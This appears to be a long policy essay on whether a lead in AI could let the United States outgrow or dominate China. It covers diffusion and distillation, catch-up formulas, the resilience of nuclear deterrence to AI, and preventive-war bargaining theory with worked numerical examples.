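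Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then turn output directly into more workers, and a larger economy would grow faster. The post uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, with k = 0.01 and t in years, they grow to 4 and 1.3 after 25 years and to 10 and 1.7 after 40 years, so a twofold lead becomes sixfold.

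Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The leader could leave the others behind only if it produced more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes the same historical comparison and describes the administration's goal as American AI dominance.

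Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Competition would lead them to help German factories, for example, build advanced robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and doubts that a divided country would make one.

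A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that the effort might be easier than that. Secrets leak today because thousands of people know them. If AI systems did the research, hardly any humans would know the secrets, so spies would have almost nobody to recruit. Diffusion would then weaken just as the lead began to grow on its own. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough and one of months might be. This is speculation, but it matters for any forecast based on past diffusion, including the formula below.

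### Diffusion

Followers can learn from a leader by training on its models' outputs, reading its publications, hiring people who know its methods, or stealing the models. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. Followers also save money by waiting. Leading companies pay a premium for new training data and practice environments, which suppliers often sell to others for much less a few months later.

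Distillation has become more valuable because companies now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a hard problem and learns from the ones that work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. This trial and error is expensive, and a follower can skip much of it by training on the successful answers. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

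Copying helps a follower catch up but not overtake. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with little compute to keep pace: inventing better algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copying their innovations, and training on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Only the first gives it a chance of getting ahead, although catching up could make it easier to get ahead later. Some Chinese executives have reached a similar conclusion. According to *The Imitation Trap*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models. Chinese press reports paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to pass the leader. He reportedly also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

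### How long would a halted leader stay ahead?

The economist Li Gan has turned this idea into a formula for catch-up time, the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, each month. It also assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap, because a follower that is further behind has more left to copy. G₀ is the gap when the leader halts.

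1. When the gap is G, it shrinks at a speed of a + dG. It closes quickly at first and more slowly as less remains to copy.
2. After t months the gap is (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d.
3. The follower draws level when this equals zero, which happens when e^(dt) = 1 + dG₀/a.
4. Let u = dG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time, T = ln(1 + u)/d.

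Nobody can observe u, so Gan infers it from the size of the lead. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at a + dG₀. The lead, L, is the time it would take to cover the gap at that speed, which is G₀/(a + dG₀) months. Dividing T by L gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u.

Suppose the lead, L, is 6 months and the catch-up time, T, is 12 months, so that T/L is 2. Then u is about 3.9, since 4.9 × ln 4.9 is about 7.8, which is twice 3.9. Diffusion provides u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress, or about 80 per cent, and the follower's own research provides the rest. Diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month, which is (ln 4.9)/12. The table shows what happens after the leader stops, with the gap measured in months of progress at the leader's former speed.

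| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

After a six-month pause, nearly two months of the lead remain. At a steady rate of one month per month, none would.

Gan calculated the 80 per cent from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Independent tests support a lead in that range, but the 12 months is a judgement, because no leading country has ever paused its AI development. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead implies that 94 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead implies 58 per cent. Gan also assumes that diffusion stays proportional to the gap.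 A fuller version of the model, in which both countries' compute grows and better AI speeds up research, gives 81 per cent when fitted to the same lead and catch-up time. In that version, however, the follower's growing compute shortens the catch-up time the longer a pause lasts.

A leader that slows down keeps more of its lead than one that stops. If it advances at speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/d, and the follower never catches up as long as v is at least a. In the example, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's full speed. If the leader halved its speed, the gap would settle at a little over two months of progress at the leader's full speed.

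The formula also shows that two followers with the same lag can pose quite different threats. One that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch a halted leader in six months, while one that relied mostly on copying would take twelve. Blocking diffusion therefore has a drawback for the leader if it pushes the follower to do more of its own research. In Gan's fuller model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, but this assumes the follower's own research effort stays the same.

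### What would a slowdown cost the United States?

ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind and estimates it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. The larger number builds on the 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress derived from compute. Figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper give a similar result. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, for a combined 12- to 15-fold. At that pace, the 16-to-1 American compute advantage equals a lead of 12 to 13 months. This assumes that Chinese algorithms are as good as American ones at any given time. If that is partly because Chinese researchers learn from American work, 13 months understates how much China gains from diffusion. ChinaTalk also suspects that the true gain is larger than the institute's figure, which counts only distillation.

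ChinaTalk and Gan disagree about what would happen if diffusion stopped. In ChinaTalk's account, the gap would roughly double and then hold, because a country whose compute grows as fast as the leader's reaches each level about a year after the leader does. In Gan's simple version, the follower would move at a fifth of the leader's speed and fall further behind every month. Both accounts could give diffusion an important role today and still predict very different gaps five years after it ended.

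ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. One is for the government to restrict what companies use, for example by limiting their compute or how much AI research they automate. ChinaTalk expects this to remove a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it, partly because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. By the arithmetic above, losing half their compute would set American companies back about three months. The delay would be longer if they also had fewer chips for experiments and so found new algorithms more slowly.

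The companies could instead keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the true gap would stay about the same or even widen. This would not slow the growth of American capabilities, so it is not really pacing. It would also make the gap harder to measure, because the gap between released models would shrink even though the true gap did not.

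ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. That may be too confident for AI research. Coding is the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement, and ChinaTalk describes it as the area where China appears to have copied most and to be closest to the United States. Coding ability is also hard to protect from copying. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a programmer who uses the model to edit files and run tests can see every action it takes. A rival can train on those actions and check the results by running the code.

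### Three paths for the gap

If the gap closes, time alone may bring something like the rough parity of 1972, giving Beijing a reason to delay serious talks until then, as Ferguson thinks Moscow did. Diffusion by itself would bring China almost level but not ahead. Better evidence of convergence would be Chinese models that lead on new and difficult tasks, or a gap that keeps shrinking after American companies have cut off copying.

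A stable gap would leave China permanently a few months behind, so an agreement would have to work between unequal powers. A gap that is stable in months can also grow in capability. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay on countries that adopt AI late, compares this to the Tour de France, where the distance between riders grows on a downhill stretch even if the time between them stays the same. If the best American models went from gaining one point a month on Epoch AI's index to gaining three, a steady six-month lead would grow from six points to 18. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that a small difference in technical skill could lead to a large difference in power during a rapid acceleration. Negotiators would need to track the gap in points as well as in months.

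With runaway divergence, parity would never arrive, and any agreement that depended on a balance in AI would have to be made before the lead became decisive. The early evidence would probably appear inside the leading companies, as research that kept speeding up without more chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly publish, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. These would give better estimates of r and m, and so of whether the loop has passed its threshold.

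A single model release is weak evidence for any of these paths. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models.

The restrictions that American companies and officials imposed in the autumn of 2026 are a better test. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. If the defences keep working and the gap stays near six months, China's own research is stronger than Khan, ChinaTalk and Gan suppose. If the gap rose to about 13 months and stopped, that would support ChinaTalk's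 view. If it kept growing, that would fit either the simple version of Gan's argument or an American lead that had begun to reinforce itself.

At about the same time, Washington also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, which makes the result harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has delayed releases because of the tighter rules. A wider gap in 2027 could therefore reflect a shortage of chips, of outputs from American models to copy, or of both. DeepSeek may be the most informative company to watch, because it is moving to Huawei's chips and so should depend less on rented American ones. If DeepSeek falls behind as quickly as the others, the loss of distillation is the likelier cause.

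## Does nuclear deterrence already protect the weaker AI power?

China may not need to catch up in AI to be safe from American domination, because it can already answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. On this argument, the parity that mattered in 1972 still exists despite a gap in AI. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, make this argument in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

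In their account, disputes between nuclear powers depend less on wealth or numbers of weapons than on which side will accept the greater risk of nuclear war, and a government will accept very large risks to defend its territory or survival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the output of North Korea. Washington still cannot make Russia or North Korea give way on the issues those governments care about most. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

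Critics make three separate objections: AI will destroy the follower's ability to retaliate, the follower's leaders will fear that it might, and AI will give the leading state kinds of power that nuclear threats cannot counter.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A state could try to disarm its rival by destroying the rival's weapons before launch, blocking the order to fire them, or shooting the missiles down in flight. To succeed, it would probably need to do all three within minutes, without a rehearsal. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could make this realistic by the mid-2030s.

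A hypothetical example shows how reliable the attack would have to be. Suppose the follower has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, before counting submarines and silos. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, one decoy design that fooled the attacker's software could save many launchers at once.

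Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks almost all radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes. Pimpale adds satellites with lasers, which he says could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow the submarines the satellites found. The wakes would have to be detectable in ordinary seas, and the drones would have to be quiet, stay out for long periods and report back without being detected. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that this would take advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

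China could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines as decoys. Chinese submarines must pass through known chokepoints to reach the open ocean, but they generally operate close to home, where the Chinese navy can protect them. The US Navy had a temporary advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible. According to Pimpale, the United States will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Filling the oceans with drones would take much longer, and other countries would see it happening. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

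AI threatens mobile missiles more directly, because much of the work of locating them is finding patterns in data that the United States probably already has. China carries some of its missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. American satellites and aircraft collect more data than analysts can review, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training software. Faster analysis would shrink the area an attacker had to hit. A truck that drives at 60 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes after a satellite spots it could be anywhere in an area of up to 2,800 square kilometres. If the attacker's weapon arrived after 10 minutes, the area would be about 310 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed would make either area four times as large.

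The attacker would have to watch every launcher at once, see through cloud and decoys, and pass each position to a weapon close enough to arrive in time. Horowitz doubts that anyone could rely on this against a rival that was hiding its forces. AI may also improve deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" that helps the side trying to hide. New satellites and weapons would take years to build, but better software for reading existing images could arrive much sooner, and the follower might never learn of it.

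A missile shield would only need to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. But its interceptors would have to tell warheads from decoys and hit warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, within half an hour. Cost has also been an obstacle. Winter-Levy puts one American plan at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not a force as large as Russia's. Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage.

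Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 per cent, and production 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, since some parts cost far more to design and test than to make, and he forecasts a tenfold saving overall. That would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His example depends on a hundredfold saving and on the follower's costs staying the same. If Chinese engineers had equally good AI a year later, Chinese missiles would get cheaper as well.

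Building a missile defence would take years, and the weaker power could use that time to find a way around it. In 2018, for example, RAND described a Russian nuclear torpedo meant to travel beneath any missile defence, crossing the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour.

The hardest threat to judge is a cyber attack that stops a government from ordering retaliation. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command network, but also the most uncertain. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An attacker would need hidden access to several independent networks, some of which may not be digital. It could not test the attack on the real target, because a failed test might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might only delay the order. British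 submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they judge that Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leaders were dead. Unlike satellites or interceptors, a cyber attack could be ready in months, and the victim might not see it coming. But AI could help the defender find and repair weaknesses just as quickly.

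An attack could also matter without fully disarming China. American policy has long been to limit the damage a rival could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If Chinese leaders thought AI had made Washington confident of destroying nine-tenths of their weapons, they might take American threats more seriously, even though the remaining tenth could devastate American cities. Most academic theorists reply that no president would accept that loss.

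The case for a lasting second strike is therefore strong if AI advances gradually, because the follower has time to respond and many of its options are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure about very fast acceleration, when months of research might overtake years of military planning. Even then, the attacker's generals and officials would be slow to act, and its president would have to risk many cities on untested software. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons. But the case depends on how quickly the follower adapts, and it weakens if the recursive self-improvement described earlier begins.

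### Why fear is enough

Deterrence depends on what leaders believe about their forces, as the strategist Karl Mueller argues in the collection that includes Fearon's paper. Governments can therefore behave dangerously even if Fearon is right about the technology. A 2018 RAND report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), warned that AI could undermine a state's sense of security even if it only modestly improved the ability to combine data about missile positions.

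A Chinese planner can count American interceptors and satellites, but he cannot see how well American software analyzes the satellite images or whether American hackers are already inside his command network. He has reason to assume the worst, because underestimating the danger could lose China its deterrent, while overestimating it would mean only extra spending and some added risk. China could respond by building more missiles, keeping more of them ready to fire, letting local commanders launch if they lose contact with Beijing, and adopting launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack.

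Each precaution makes retaliation more certain but also makes accidental war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. An officer with less time, or more faith in the system, might have passed the warning up. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second strike have little reason to take risks with AI in nuclear operations, while insecure states may hand more decisions to machines to save time. A frightened country's precautions therefore make its rival less safe too. American planners would see more Chinese missiles on alert and might respond in kind, even though neither side had built anything that could disarm the other.

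Some of this has already begun, though AI is only one cause. Pimpale expects the prospect of cheap missile defences to change policy long before anyone builds them. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, published in September 2026, the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals in response to perceived gaps in deterrence. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which War on the Rocks calls a valuable first step. But that agreement covers who decides to launch, so it does not reassure a government that its weapons would survive.

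Fear could also lead a follower to attack the leader's AI programme, a possibility discussed in the next section. In the Cold War, each government could tell that the other's submarines were still hidden and that nobody had built a national missile shield. With AI, the follower may keep a secure second strike but have no way to be sure of it.

### Power that nuclear threats cannot answer

A country that leads in AI might gain power over China through growth, science or influence without ever threatening its nuclear forces. Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. No government would start a nuclear war because a rival sold better robots, took over export markets or drew away its allies, even though enough of these losses could leave it far weaker.

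Winter-Levy and Lalwani answer that economic sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations have a poor record of forcing nuclear-armed states to do anything they strongly oppose. North Korea is their best example, but it also shows how little nuclear weapons protect. Its government has kept power and its territory, while the country remains poor and isolated. Nuclear weapons could probably protect China's government and territory too, but China is far richer and wants much more than survival. Chinese leaders could reasonably fear an American economy that outgrew theirs, as in Forethought's example, even if they were confident in their nuclear deterrent.

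Nuclear weapons are also of little use against individuals or small groups. Fearon sees less danger in war between great powers than in AI that helps such people make biological or chemical weapons, or spread propaganda that breaks up societies. Both governments face that danger, whichever one leads in AI.

The nuclear balance therefore gives the weaker AI power some basic protection, but not parity. It makes invasion or an ultimatum extremely dangerous for the leader, and it gives the follower some bargaining power that does not depend on AI. It does not determine how the two share the gains from AI or who sets the rules.

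### Promising to leave the deterrent alone

If the floor is worth keeping, the leader could promise not to use AI to undermine it. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that states could make such a promise believable by adding a security processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove facts about what the chip had computed and, in some versions, block forbidden work. Both governments would first have to trust the chips. If inspectors examined one in every 1,000 chips at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered chips.

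Aarne and Petrie use the term "sovereignty guarantee" for a promise that a state's AI work will not threaten others' security, in particular their nuclear deterrents. Under such a guarantee, the stronger state could keep its lead and most of the benefits. Some of the promise would be fairly easy to check. The ABM Treaty, for example, limited missile defences without any special chips. Such chips could add evidence about what known data centres were doing.

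They could not show that nobody was inventing a new way to find submarines or stop missiles. To check that, inspectors would have to monitor a country's whole research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might become less impossible if AI systems on guaranteed chips did most research, but it would be very intrusive. Chips outside the scheme would remain a gap. Even a guaranteed chip may be unable to identify the purpose of its work, and Aarne and Petrie say it would be hard for one to detect whether it was controlling a drone. Software that finds trucks in satellite images would be similarly hard to classify.

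If the follower let the leader race ahead in exchange for a promise to leave its nuclear deterrent alone, it could be far behind in technology and wealth by the time an unforeseen threat to its missiles appeared. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect followers to use their leverage early and ask for limits on the AI gap itself, while leaders would much prefer to promise only to leave the deterrent alone.

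Pimpale doubts that a leader would promise even that much, since only the follower would gain. But the leader's cities are at risk if a frightened rival puts its missiles on hair-trigger alert, so the leader has a reason to reassure it. Limits on interceptors, radar satellites and undersea sensors would cover the threats that take years to build and that other countries can see. They would not cover image analysis and cyber attack, which give the follower the most reason to be afraid and could improve within months.

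## Why might a state that is falling behind attack?

Nuclear weapons can protect a follower's territory, but they do not stop the leader from growing stronger. A follower that expects to be much weaker in a few years may decide that it would do better to fight now, which is called a preventive attack. A state launches a pre-emptive attack when it expects its rival to strike within hours or days. A preventive attack can happen without a crisis if the follower's government believes a forecast that its rival will grow stronger.

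### Why a bargain may fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer. Imagine two states disputing a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon found two convincing explanations for why governments that weigh costs and benefits sensibly sometimes fail to agree on one.

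Two problems can keep states from reaching a bargain that would avoid war. One is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and determination that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate. The dispute over the size of the American lead in AI is an example. The other is the commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to reopen a bargain, because no court or police force can make states keep their word. Writers on preventive war had often treated a rival's growth as reason enough to attack. Fearon objected that a rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer its rival concessions. He argued that growth leads to war only when the rising state cannot make that offer binding.

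More information does not always prevent war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points to Britain in the 1930s, which made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. By late August 1939 it knew a good deal more, and its foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate him. Powell argues formally that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. He finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over things that affect later bargaining strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938.

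### A worked example

A leader and a follower divide a prize worth 1 each year. Both value next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so all the prizes from now on are worth 10 today. The winner of a war keeps all of them. Fighting reduces the follower's payoff by 1, and the follower's chance of winning falls from 45 per cent this year to 15 per cent from next year on.

1. Fighting now is worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5 to the follower.
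2. Fighting next year would be worth only 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 0.5, so from then on the leader need not offer more than that to keep the peace.
3. The most the leader can credibly offer today is the whole of this year's prize plus the discounted value of next year's position, which is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.
4. The follower attacks, because 3.5 is more than 1.45.

Both sides would prefer a different deal, in which the leader gives the follower 0.4 of the prize every year forever. The follower would then get 4 in total and the leader 6, whereas war would give the leader only 5.5, before counting its own costs. But after a year the leader could cut the follower's share to 0.05, and the follower would then gain nothing by fighting. The follower can foresee this, so the promise of 0.4 is worth little to it.

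The outcome depends on how far the follower's chance is about to fall.

| Follower's chance of winning from next year | Value of war now | Best credible peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.5 | 1.45 | War |
| 30% | 3.5 | 2.80 | War |
| 38% | 3.5 | 3.52 | Peace |
| 40% | 3.5 | 3.70 | Peace |

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the follower's chance of winning fell from 45 to 15 per cent by five points a year, the leader could keep the peace throughout, but it would have to give the follower 0.8 of the prize in the first year and a little less each year, down to 0.55 in the sixth. If the same 30-point fall happened in one year, the leader would have no time to make these concessions.

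The present gap matters less. A follower with a 15 per cent chance of winning would gain 0.5 by fighting, even if that chance were about to fall to zero, and this year's prize alone is worth twice as much. On these figures, a follower with less than a 20 per cent chance never does better by attacking. The danger is greatest when the two sides are still fairly close and one expects to fall far behind soon.

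### The RAND study

A lead in AI that stays at six months for a decade may therefore be less dangerous than one that looks about to become a decisive advantage. Recursive self-improvement is the most likely cause of a sudden change in the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of great-power war unless it can keep the work secret, its rivals do not understand the stakes, or its rivals think they can still win. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy probably impossible at the scale required. If the race is close enough for rivals to think they can win, the leader cannot be sure of winning either.

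The fullest study of the question comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states into war. By AGI they mean AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They leave the technical question aside, assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and ask what governments would do about it. From the literature on preventive war they draw a set of variables, which they then apply to three scenarios. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) quotes the four main ones:

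- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders believe conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The worked example includes the first three and assumes the fourth, since its leader takes as much from the follower as it can. A follower that expected better treatment would have less reason to fight.

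Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of an attack is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state to adopt AGI to keep its advantage. Even then, a government would attack only if it believed that force could stop the rival without setting off a general war as ruinous as falling behind. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the pressure to attack falls, because states that are behind expect to have time to catch up.

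RAND's final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the earlier conclusion that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. That conclusion comes from reasoning through scenarios, since there has been no past race for AGI to check it against. It is plausible mainly because many conditions would have to hold at once for war to break out.

RAND also finds that an attack is relatively more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent it. The same arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose a leader has an 85 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost it 1. If it expects the follower to recover, cutting its own chance to 55 per cent next year, the leader is now the state facing decline. Fighting now is worth 7.5 to it, and the best peaceful offer is worth about 5. The leader would also have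 AGI to fight with and already know what AGI could do, while the follower would have to act on a forecast. American officials had a similar debate about the atomic bomb in the late 1940s.

Other writers reach darker conclusions from the same theory. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's two causes to the approach of superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that estimates of the risk vary widely, with Burdette's study at the low end. The theory can't settle the question because the risk depends on what leaders come to believe about AI. A RAND exercise, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI, hints at how much those beliefs matter. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite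 Potential* that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

The example assumes that the follower can see the shift coming. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines what happens when it can't. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons rather than from unplanned economic growth. If a rival could see every such decision, the threat of a preventive war would usually deter a state from arming, so neither the shift nor the war would happen. But a state that can hide its programme may try to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may attack on incomplete evidence.

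Debs and Monteiro conclude that the better preventive wars work, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming, because an attacker that expects an easy success will act on weaker evidence. Their main case is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, after which investigators found no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

AI fits only part of this theory. American companies are building it mainly for profit, with commercial rivals close behind, so a foreign threat of war would be less likely to stop them than to stop a government weapons programme. Patell and Guest add that Chinese military researchers already saw Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Beijing could therefore mistake a purely commercial success for a military programme. The theory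 fits better when it comes to evidence, because satellites cannot show a rival what is happening inside a data centre. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, another forum post, argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, which gives rivals an incentive to act early.

### Why the follower might hold back

The same difficulty of seeing the change could mean that the follower never acts, because its best opportunity might have passed by the time it was sure. But a large American advance would probably not surprise Beijing completely. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that the companies' security could prevent it.

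Chinese leaders might see the advance but doubt its importance. According to the institute, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers anywhere are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Such scepticism reduces the risk of war, but it has to be fairly strong to prevent an attack. In the worked example, a follower that expects its chance of winning either to fall to 15 per cent or to stay at 45 per cent attacks if it thinks the fall is more than about 24 per cent likely. Scepticism could also disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be most likely if the other side's AI were visibly undergoing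 an intelligence explosion, when the follower would have the least time to negotiate.

A follower that expects to catch up has less to fear from falling behind. In the example, it keeps the peace if it expects to recover its old position after two years of weakness, but attacks if it expects to need three. Copying from the leader may make recovery quick, but catching up is harder while the leader is still advancing at full speed. The follower also has to believe that the leader will let it recover, and RAND's finding about monopolies suggests that this may be harder to count on than the ability to catch up.

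The strongest reason not to attack is the risk of nuclear retaliation. Suppose the follower would lose 1 in a limited war, as before, and another 10, as much as all the future prizes are worth, if the war turned nuclear. It would then attack only if it thought the risk of escalation was below 25 per cent. Its own nuclear weapons also reduce its incentive to attack, because they limit how far its bargaining position can fall. If they kept its chance at 40 per cent instead of 15, it would have no reason to attack. If AI threatened those weapons, the follower would have more to lose by waiting.

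Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. That precedent is mixed, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes his military chiefs wanted and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A state that is behind in AI would also have options short of open war, and some strategists want to make the threat of sabotage a standing deterrent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also doubt that an attack would succeed, since it is unclear whether cyber attacks could eliminate an AI programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power's territory. An AI race could also lead to war indirectly,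 they argue, by making a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from the island.

### What an agreement would have to change

An agreement that only recorded the present balance of power would not solve the commitment problem, because the follower fears the future balance. The most direct remedy is to slow the shift. In the worked example, spreading a 30-point fall over six years makes a settlement possible every year, although the leader has to give up more than half the prize each year. Limits on frontier development could slow the shift if they held back the growth of the leader's power, not just the release of its models.

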